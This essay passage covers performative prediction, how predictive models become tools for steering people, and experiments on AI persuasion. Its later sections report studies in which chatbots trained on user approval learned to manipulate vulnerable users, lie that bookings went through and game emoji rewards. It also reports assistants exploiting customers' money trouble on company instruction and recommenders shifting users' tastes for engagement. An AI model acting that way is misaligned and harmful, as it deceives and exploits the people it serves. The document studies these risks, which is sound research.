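Suppose a website forecasts each week how full a car park will be, and more people stay at home when the forecast is higher. If the website forecasts that f% of the spaces will fill up, (60 − 0.5f)% do, so a forecast of 40% comes true. Suppose the website starts by forecasting 60%, which is how full the car park would be if it forecast that nobody would come. Only 30% of the spaces fill up. The website then forecasts 30%, which brings people back, and 45% fill up. If it keeps using each week's result as the next forecast, the forecasts alternate above and below 40%, and each is half as far from 40% as the last.

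Now suppose people react three times as strongly:

outcome = 100 − 1.5 × forecast

The correct forecast is still 40, since 100 − 60 = 40. But the same method now moves away from 40, even when it starts very close.

| Week | Weaker reaction: forecast | Outcome | Stronger reaction: forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 42 | 37 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 37 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
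| 4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 33.3 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 50.1 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 24.8 | 62.8 |

The swings grow until the car park is full one Saturday and empty the next, and they never stop. The website could avoid this by always publishing the midpoint between its last forecast and the last outcome. Its forecasts would then go from 42 to 39.5 to 40.1 and soon settle at 40. So it can be possible to find the fixed point even when the obvious method fails.

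### Performative prediction

Developers of machine learning systems do something similar when they retrain a model on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A prediction is performative if it changes the behaviour it is about. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan and charges her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay.

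They write θ for the settings of the model, such as the weight a bank gives to each fact about an applicant. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the whole population's data and outcomes after the model with those settings has come into use. For the beach, θ is the forecast and D(θ) is the number of spaces that fill up in response. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, retraining picks the settings with the smallest average error on the data that the previous settings produced:

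θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is then the best model for the population that it has itself helped to create:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

This is the fixed point of 1954 again, for a whole model instead of one number. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

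ε < γ / β

ε is the most that the population can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The beach example meets this condition when the slope is −0.5 but not when it is −1.5.

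If ε is too large, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point. The outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Ines behaves the same way.

Researchers still rely on this condition, for instance in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that retraining can quickly become unstable if people's reactions jump, and institutions often create such jumps themselves. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in a student's forecast can decide whether she gets help.

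In his 2025 paper, Perdomo shows that forecasters can cope with jumps by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Suppose an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and just over 50% will be right on average, because the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second.

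Her forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because she always says about 50%. If she had said 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, so she would have been off by one percentage point and people would have known what to expect. A forecaster judged on accuracy may therefore score best by making people easier to predict, which the next section discusses.

When forecasts match outcomes, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the forecaster understands people or influences them. For example, if a bank charges high interest to customers it considers risky and many of them fail to repay, the bank can't tell from its records how many would have repaid at a lower interest rate.

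### Opponents who try to be unpredictable

In a chase, a war or a game of poker, each side has a strong reason to prove the other's forecasts wrong. Morgenstern's favourite example came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can board a boat to the Continent, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. His enemy Moriarty is following and will kill him if they get off at the same station. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should go to Dover, and so on without end.

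John von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way out in 1944, in their book on game theory. They gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on. Holmes should then use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with carefully selected odds. He should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. Moriarty's average payoff is then the same wherever he goes:

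- Dover: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40
- Canterbury: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40

By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%. He and Holmes will then meet 48% of the time, and Holmes can't do better against a clever opponent.

Holmes could even print his odds in the newspaper, because knowing them wouldn't help Moriarty. The forecast "He will get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%" can therefore stay true after it is published. Scriven objects that a defier can falsify announced odds just as easily as an announced choice. That is true, but the defier can end up worse off. If Holmes got off at Canterbury 90% of the time instead and Moriarty found out, Moriarty could wait there and raise his average payoff from 40 to 85.

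More options also help the side that wants to be unpredictable. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one city against a missile attack, with a 75% chance of success if it picks the right one. The defence works 37.5% of the time if the attacker chooses at random between two cities, and 15% of the time if there are five.

People are poor at choosing at random in their heads, as the matching-pennies machines showed, and Neuringer (1986) calls this failure "a robust finding". But anyone can choose by tossing a coin, and then even the best model can do no better than chance. Doing so means giving up choosing what they prefer, so it makes sense only when being predictable would be worse for them.

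### Newcomb's predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented a thought experiment in which people know that a forecast about them exists but not what it is. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a predictor that is almost always right put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

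Philosophers disagree about what you should do. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you will get $1,000 more. The dispute is about whether to decide based on what your choice predicts or what it causes, the same distinction as in the rain dance.

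It doesn't require a superhuman predictor. If the predictor is right with probability a about either choice, the average winnings are

- closed box only: a × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The first is larger whenever a is greater than 0.5005. Even Hagelbarger's machine, at 53.3%, would be accurate enough if it did as well here.

Whatever the right choice is, the story contains no contradiction. You know that a prediction exists and may badly want to prove it wrong, but you can't deliberately do the opposite of a forecast when you don't know what it says. If the closed box were made of glass, you could take both boxes when you saw the million and only the glass box when you saw that it was empty. The predictor would be wrong either way, even though you were the same person and it understood you just as well, because you could now see its forecast.

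If the glass box is empty, defying the predictor also means leaving behind the $1,000 in the other box. Most people would take the money, so a predictor could be right about them even when they can see inside the glass box.

### Secrecy and motive

Defiance therefore limits a predictor only if the person being predicted can find out or work out the forecast and also wants to prove it wrong. Seldon's secrecy axiom and Anderton's access to his own reports in "The Minority Report" both concern the first condition. People have no wish to disprove most everyday forecasts, such as one that they will buy milk this week. A forecast can also go wrong without defiance when people use it to make better plans, as in the beach example, but the forecaster can try to allow for their reaction.

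A manipulator has no reason to publish its forecasts, so this limit offers its targets little protection. But a manipulator may reveal a forecast by acting on it. Scriven describes an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer from the refusal that the insurer expects another crash, and he may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven advises a predictor who has secret information and faces an alert opponent to save that information until using it will gain a lot, because each use gives the opponent a chance to notice and adapt. An AI system that influences someone a little every day has to act on its forecasts every day. This gives the target many chances to work out what the system expects of her, but only if she knows that her behaviour is being predicted and pays attention.

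## How does a model of people become a means of steering them?

A forecast becomes a means of steering when a system uses it to choose its own next action. The system can do this in a loop:

1. Observe the person and what she has done so far.
2. Predict how she would respond to each available action.
3. Take the action with the best predicted result.
4. Observe what she does.
5. Update the model and start again.

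If h is everything the system has observed about her, a is an action and r is the result it is scored on, step 3 picks the a that maximises

E[r | h, do(a)]

The result might be a click, a sale or a thumbs-up. Nothing in the loop checks whether it is good for her.

### Which predictions the loop needs

The do(a) in the formula means the loop, like the shop with one coupon, needs causal knowledge. Past records can mislead a shop about the effects of its actions.

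Suppose a shop has always sent its advert to regular customers, 60% of whom buy, and never to occasional customers, 10% of whom buy. In its records, people who got the advert are six times as likely to buy. The shop then runs a proper test by sending the advert to a random half of each group (the numbers are invented):

| Customers | Buy with the advert | Buy without it | Effect of the advert |
|---|---|---|---|
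| Regular | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Occasional | 16% | 10% | 6 points |

The advert works three times as well on the people who never received it.

Records can even suggest the opposite of the right action. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors were already treating them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have put these patients in danger.

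The loop can correct such mistakes if the system sometimes varies its actions at random, as websites do when they show different versions of a page to different visitors. If it always takes the action it currently rates best, it learns little about the others.

### An adversary trained on imitation people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system and tested it on real people. Training it directly on people would have taken far too many rounds, so they trained it on an imitation:

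1. They collected records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions.
2. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, to predict a person's next choice from what had happened so far.
3. They trained a second system, the adversary, against the learner model for hundreds of thousands of steps. It earned a reward whenever the learner model did what the researchers wanted.
4. They let the adversary play against new people recruited online.

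This is the plan of experimenting on a copied brain, except that the copy was a network with at most ten memory cells.

In one game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiley or a sad face after each choice. The adversary set in advance which squares would give a reward in each round, to make people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply reward one square more often. The 157 participants still chose the target square 70% of the time.

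In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square, so those rewards went unseen. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly assigned more rewards to the target square. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

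In another game, which had 350 rounds, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about each person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

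The last game was a ten-round version of the trust game. In each round, a participant chose how much of 20 units to send to the adversary. That amount was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to send back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments and gave nothing back in the last round. The same method can also steer people towards a fairer result. Another version aimed to make both sides' total earnings equal, and with 155 other participants it left a smaller gap than either the selfish version or the random partner.

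Dezfouli and colleagues also tested how much the adversary depended on having the right model. In the game with two squares, the adversary trained on human data got simulated human players to choose the target 76.4% of the time, while an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the same players to choose it 58.1% of the time. With no influence, the rate would be 50%, so most of the first adversary's success came from modelling how people in particular learn.

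### How far do these games carry over?

The games made steering easy. The adversary controlled every reward or every shape that people saw. Participants had no prior reason to prefer one square to the other, earned only a cent for each smiley face, and had no friend to consult or rival service to switch to. Someone choosing a pension or a political party has all of these defences to some extent.

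The 70% is also hard to interpret because it is compared with an even split. A simple schedule designed by hand, such as one that gives generous rewards for choosing the target square at the start, might also have produced a preference. The test on people doesn't show how much better the trained adversary did than such a schedule would have.

An adversary also tends to push people into situations missing from the ordinary data, where the learner model's predictions are least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. These unreliable predictions may be one reason real people chose the target square less often than simulated ones, although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants could explain the gap. Everyday life has far more unfamiliar situations than a two-button game.

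On the other hand, the adversaries did all this using no personal information except a person's choices in the game. Many apps hold years of data about their users and decide which rewards, rankings and notifications they see. George, Iyer and colleagues argue in *Attractor Inversion* that there has been no practical way to detect whether such systems covertly use rewards to steer people. They model the people in such experiments with networks of only four units, and propose an auditing method based on these networks.

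### Changing people to improve the score

A system that recommends articles may be scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise that score by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose half of a site's users have varied tastes, and the system predicts their clicks 60% of the time. The other half read only about football, and the system predicts their clicks 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If most of the readers with varied tastes leave and football fans come to make up 90% of users, its accuracy rises to 87%, even though its model hasn't improved.

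Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself caused. The shift can come from a change in who uses the system or in what its users like. It is a kind of performative prediction, and it isn't always harmful. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the crash it predicted.

Whether a system exploits such shifts can depend on how its developers train it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a system that had to predict two random numbers, both of which averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the system guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training almost never led the system to accept a worse guess now for a better one later, but it often did so under population-based training, in which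 developers train many copies at once and repeatedly replace the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. A copy that happens to make its own future task easier scores well and survives, even though nobody told it to plan ahead.

They got a similar result with a simulated news site, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster. The researchers had built the articles' influence on users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how strong that influence is on real sites. In the number test, they largely prevented the problem by moving the copies between environments, so that no copy benefited from its own sacrifices, but this didn't work well on the simulated news site.

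The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that recommendation algorithms have a similar incentive to change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, argues that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement benefits from making its users' preferences easier to satisfy. In its simulation, users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they are shown, and people with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged. The table shows how well the recommended items matched users' tastes at the time and their original tastes (higher is better).

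| What the recommender maximised | Match with current tastes | Match with original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender scored 31% higher than the short-term one on users' current tastes, but its choices were worthless when judged by their original tastes. A company that measured only engagement would have considered it the best of the three. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past interactions to estimate how a new recommender would change people's tastes. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, although it underestimated how far the unpenalised long-term one would shift tastes. A company could in principle run this check before release. But the simulated users follow a fairly simple rule, and the researchers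 chose a setting in which shifting tastes raises a recommender's score.

Evidence from real platforms is much less clear. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing the content people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences. These studies show that recommenders can influence people, but not that any recommender has learned to do so to improve its score. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 on a large field experiment during the 2020 American election. People whose Facebook and Instagram feeds showed posts in chronological order for three months used the platforms less, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on political attitudes. It doesn't rule out slower effects, or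 effects on tastes in music or shopping.

### Chatbots that learn whom to exploit

A chatbot's developer can also train it on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that almost always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process.

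Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings tested. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political views, and played down the risks of harmful actions that people were considering. When a booking tool failed, it told customers their booking had gone through.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This requires only a rough model of people, since the chatbot just has to tell two kinds of user apart. The behaviour is also hard to detect, as the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests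 for flattery and toxic language.

Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

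All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad advice. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would behave this way.

A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the outcome also depends on the model and the setting. It trained 11 small models with simulated users, half of whom were gameable. After training, one of them told an approval-seeking aspiring fashion model that she would "be a fool not to try" smoking to stay thin. But it suggested healthier ways to relax to a cautious new parent who had been advised to smoke.

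In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less than smaller ones did, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the general advice and politics settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal partly to how the chatbot could identify gameable users. The therapy prompts described users' character openly, while in the other settings the chatbot had to infer it from how they wrote. Larger models may be better at making that inference, in which case greater skill at reading people could make this kind of targeting worse.

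A chatbot can also target vulnerable people without any training on their feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models for advice on everyday decisions, then told each one, as a company might, to promote the option it had not recommended. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it used her money trouble as a reason to take it.

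Fourteen of the models promoted the company's choice, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, saying money was tight made this kind of exploitation 10.4 percentage points more likely than saying money was no issue. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew it well. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's choice. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote but not whether customers followed the advice.

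### Steering with a poor long-range model

A system that gets frequent feedback doesn't need to predict far ahead, just as the pinball player doesn't if he can nudge the ball after every bounce. It can steer someone even if it misjudges the effect of its own actions. In an invented example, a video app is designed to raise Leo's viewing from 20 minutes a day to 60. Its model predicts that each extra daily notification will add 10 minutes, but the real figure is 5. In the first week the app sends four extra notifications a day, and Leo watches 40 minutes. Because he is still 20 minutes short, the app adds two more in the second week, which brings him to 50. In the third week it adds another, which brings him to 55. The app's predictions are wrong every time, but Leo is soon close to the target. If the app had fixed its plan at the start, he would have stayed at 40 minutes.

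If the real effect of an action is k times the predicted effect, each correction multiplies the remaining gap by

1 − k

For Leo, k is 0.5, so the gap halves each week. The gap shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, so the app can still succeed if it greatly overestimates its influence or underestimates it by almost half. But it has to get the direction right. If notifications annoy Leo so much that he watches less, k is negative and every correction widens the gap. Real people also respond less consistently than this. Leo might respond to the first four notifications and mute the rest.

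Meta has used this kind of short-range feedback with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, then trained the chatbot to write replies that the model rated highly. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts had correlated at 0.95. The team found it much harder to model long-term results, such as whether people would keep using the chatbot.

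The short-term model was enough to change what users did. In a test with real users, the version trained hardest to earn hearts got 28% more hearts than the ordinary version. Only about one message in a thousand normally gets a heart, so the increase was roughly three hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot mostly became more cheerful, which isn't manipulation in itself. But it was less helpful by the team's own measure, and too much of this training taught it to collect hearts by ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

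The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study also learned to exploit people from conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges didn't make them much more harmful, but this training was unstable, so better methods might give a different result.

Short-range feedback works less well when a system has to give something up first. In the trust game, the selfish adversary repaid people generously in the early rounds and made up the loss later. A system that maximised only its immediate gain would have kept everything in the first round, and most people would probably have sent it less in the second.

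## Does knowing the individual make AI persuasion stronger?

Knowing something about a person helps a persuader only if it leads to a different message that works better on that person than a generic one would. Researchers call tailoring a message to a person "personalisation", or "microtargeting" when advertisers and political campaigns do it to many small groups at once.

### Two messages and two types of people

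Suppose a charity can send each person one of two messages. Half of the public is type 1 and half is type 2. The table shows the share of each type that each message persuades (the numbers are invented).

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Message B | 7% | 9% | 8% |

If the charity can't tell the types apart, it should send A to everyone, which persuades 9%. If it knew everyone's type, it would send A to type 1 and B to type 2, and persuade 10.5%. Now suppose it guesses each person's type and is right 60% of the time:

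- Type 1: 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 7% = 10%
- Type 2: 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 6% = 7.8%

The average is 8.9%, slightly below the 9% the charity would have persuaded by sending everyone A. If a share p of its guesses are right, it persuades (6.5 + 4p)% of people, so profiling beats sending everyone A only when p is above 0.625. This is one reason it matters that digital twins are still poor at telling one person from another.

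Even perfect knowledge of people's types adds only 1.5 points, because type 1 people get A either way and type 2 people gain just 3 points. The charity might do better by improving A. If a new version persuaded 14% of type 1 and 8% of type 2, sending it to everyone would persuade 11%. If one message worked best on both types, knowing people's types wouldn't help the charity choose what to send.

### Targeting with single messages

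Advertisers were personalising adverts long before they had chatbots. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook adverts matched to people's personalities got more clicks and sales than mismatched ones. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues used earlier tests of political adverts to choose which advert to show to which people. This was more persuasive than simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the best advert, but mainly on one of the two policies they studied. Sorting people by more than one characteristic was no more persuasive than sorting them by one.

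Writing a different advert for every kind of person used to be expensive, but language models do it cheaply. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to people's personality, politics or moral values. Other early results were weaker. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) describe one experiment in which tailoring GPT-4's political messages to people's demographic and political data made no significant difference, and another in which adverts rewritten to suit people's personalities were only slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

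These experiments used messages that people read once. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that personalisation might help more in a conversation, where the AI can respond to what the person says.

### A debate with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people recruited online. Each participant spent about ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

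The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal facts about the participant. It shows the change in the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |

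An 81% increase in the odds would turn a 50% chance into a 64% chance. To find out what the personal facts added, we have to compare GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. Only the first result is statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the facts made the difference.

The original article reported that this difference was also significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the P value to 0.07. Personal facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%. With only 150 debates of each kind, the experiment was too small to tell whether the facts did nothing or more than doubled the odds.

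The study also shows little about how GPT-4 used the facts. Its arguments with and without them were very similar in length, tone and the other features that Salvi and colleagues measured, although these measures could miss a change in which argument it chose. GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which may make picking the right argument for the listener matter more than usual.

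### A test with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than in a control group that had no such conversation. The study later appeared in *Science*.

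The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

1. They put the person's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, into the prompt.
2. They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.
3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use the same information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

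Together these methods added an average of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of them ever added more than one point. Personalisation therefore had a real effect, but one that is only about 5% of the average effect of a conversation. Other changes did more:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
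| A reward model, without personal data, choosing replies for open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Predicting people's reactions in this way added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, even without information about each individual. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained heavily, it added only about 0.63 points, not much more than personalisation did.

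The two prompts that told a model to focus on the listener also did badly, working less well than the basic prompt. One used moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and the other used deep canvassing, which means drawing out their experiences and listening without judgement. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

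The 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having personal information in advance. A chatbot without it still learns about someone from what she writes during the conversation, and it could ask for the rating and explanation that the first method supplied. The results therefore don't show that understanding the listener is of little use. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of this advantage may come from answering the person's own objections, which is a kind of personalisation. But a conversation also has room for more facts, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

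These experiments also used little personal data. A few demographic facts barely help a digital twin answer as a particular person would, so it isn't surprising that they barely helped a persuader. None of the experiments tested a model that had read years of a participant's messages.

### How AI beat expert persuaders

If AI is persuasive because it reads people well, skilled humans should come closest to matching it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. The listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

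Three of the experiments were about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best could win up to £1,000. Many of the debaters came back for a second round after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) |
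|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

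To find out why the AI was more persuasive, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasiveness.

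That figure comes from only 13 group averages. The slower AI also differed from the normal one in more than the number of claims it made, and listeners felt both less informed and less understood. Still, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their sense of being understood. Most likely, the AI won mainly by saying more.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why saying more works. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to include the one that suits the listener. In the invented example, suppose the charity sends everyone both messages, and each person responds only to the one that works better on her type. It then persuades 12% of type 1 and 9% of type 2, or 10.5% overall. That is the same share it would persuade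 if it knew everyone's type, so a persuader who can use every argument may not need to know who is listening.

Persuading people with true claims isn't manipulation. However, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. In the 2025 study, about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate. An AI could therefore mislead many people without a detailed model of any of them.

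### Does AI plan around what a listener knows and wants?

Some persuasion requires knowing the listener, for example when a fact that would win over one person would put off another. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people know, believe and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use this ability to plan how to change someone's mind, which they call planning theory of mind.

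In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, but the listener knows only some of them. In one round, the persuader wants proposal A and the listener prefers C. The game then works like this:

1. If the listener learns that A would speed up AI development, which she wants, and that C would make AI less safe, she switches to A.
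2. If she also learns that B would speed up development and increase public trust, she switches to B, and the persuader loses.

The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and keep quiet about others. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, and in the other half had to find out by asking. The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

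There were three kinds of listener. The first was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew, answered questions honestly and never volunteered anything. The others were a person playing a role with assigned preferences and a person with their own preferences. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed against the program at most about 10% of the time.

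| Listener | o3, told about the listener | o3, not told | Human, told | Human, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with her own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 used information about the listener very well when it had it, but failed to seek it out when it didn't. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) had already used the game to test o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. That model also did worse than people when it had to find out about the listener.

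The weakness hardly mattered when the listeners were people. When o3 had no information about the role-players, it asked them a question about once every two or three games, yet it persuaded half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have succeeded with the program only 2% of the time. People often volunteer what they want to know, and they may go along with a persuader when they have nothing to lose. Human persuaders benefited from this too, so skilful planning wasn't the main reason they succeeded with people either.

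The results don't prove that o3 lacks a model of other minds. It may have failed against the program because it is bad at planning over several steps, or because it expected a more cooperative partner. Newer models may do better.

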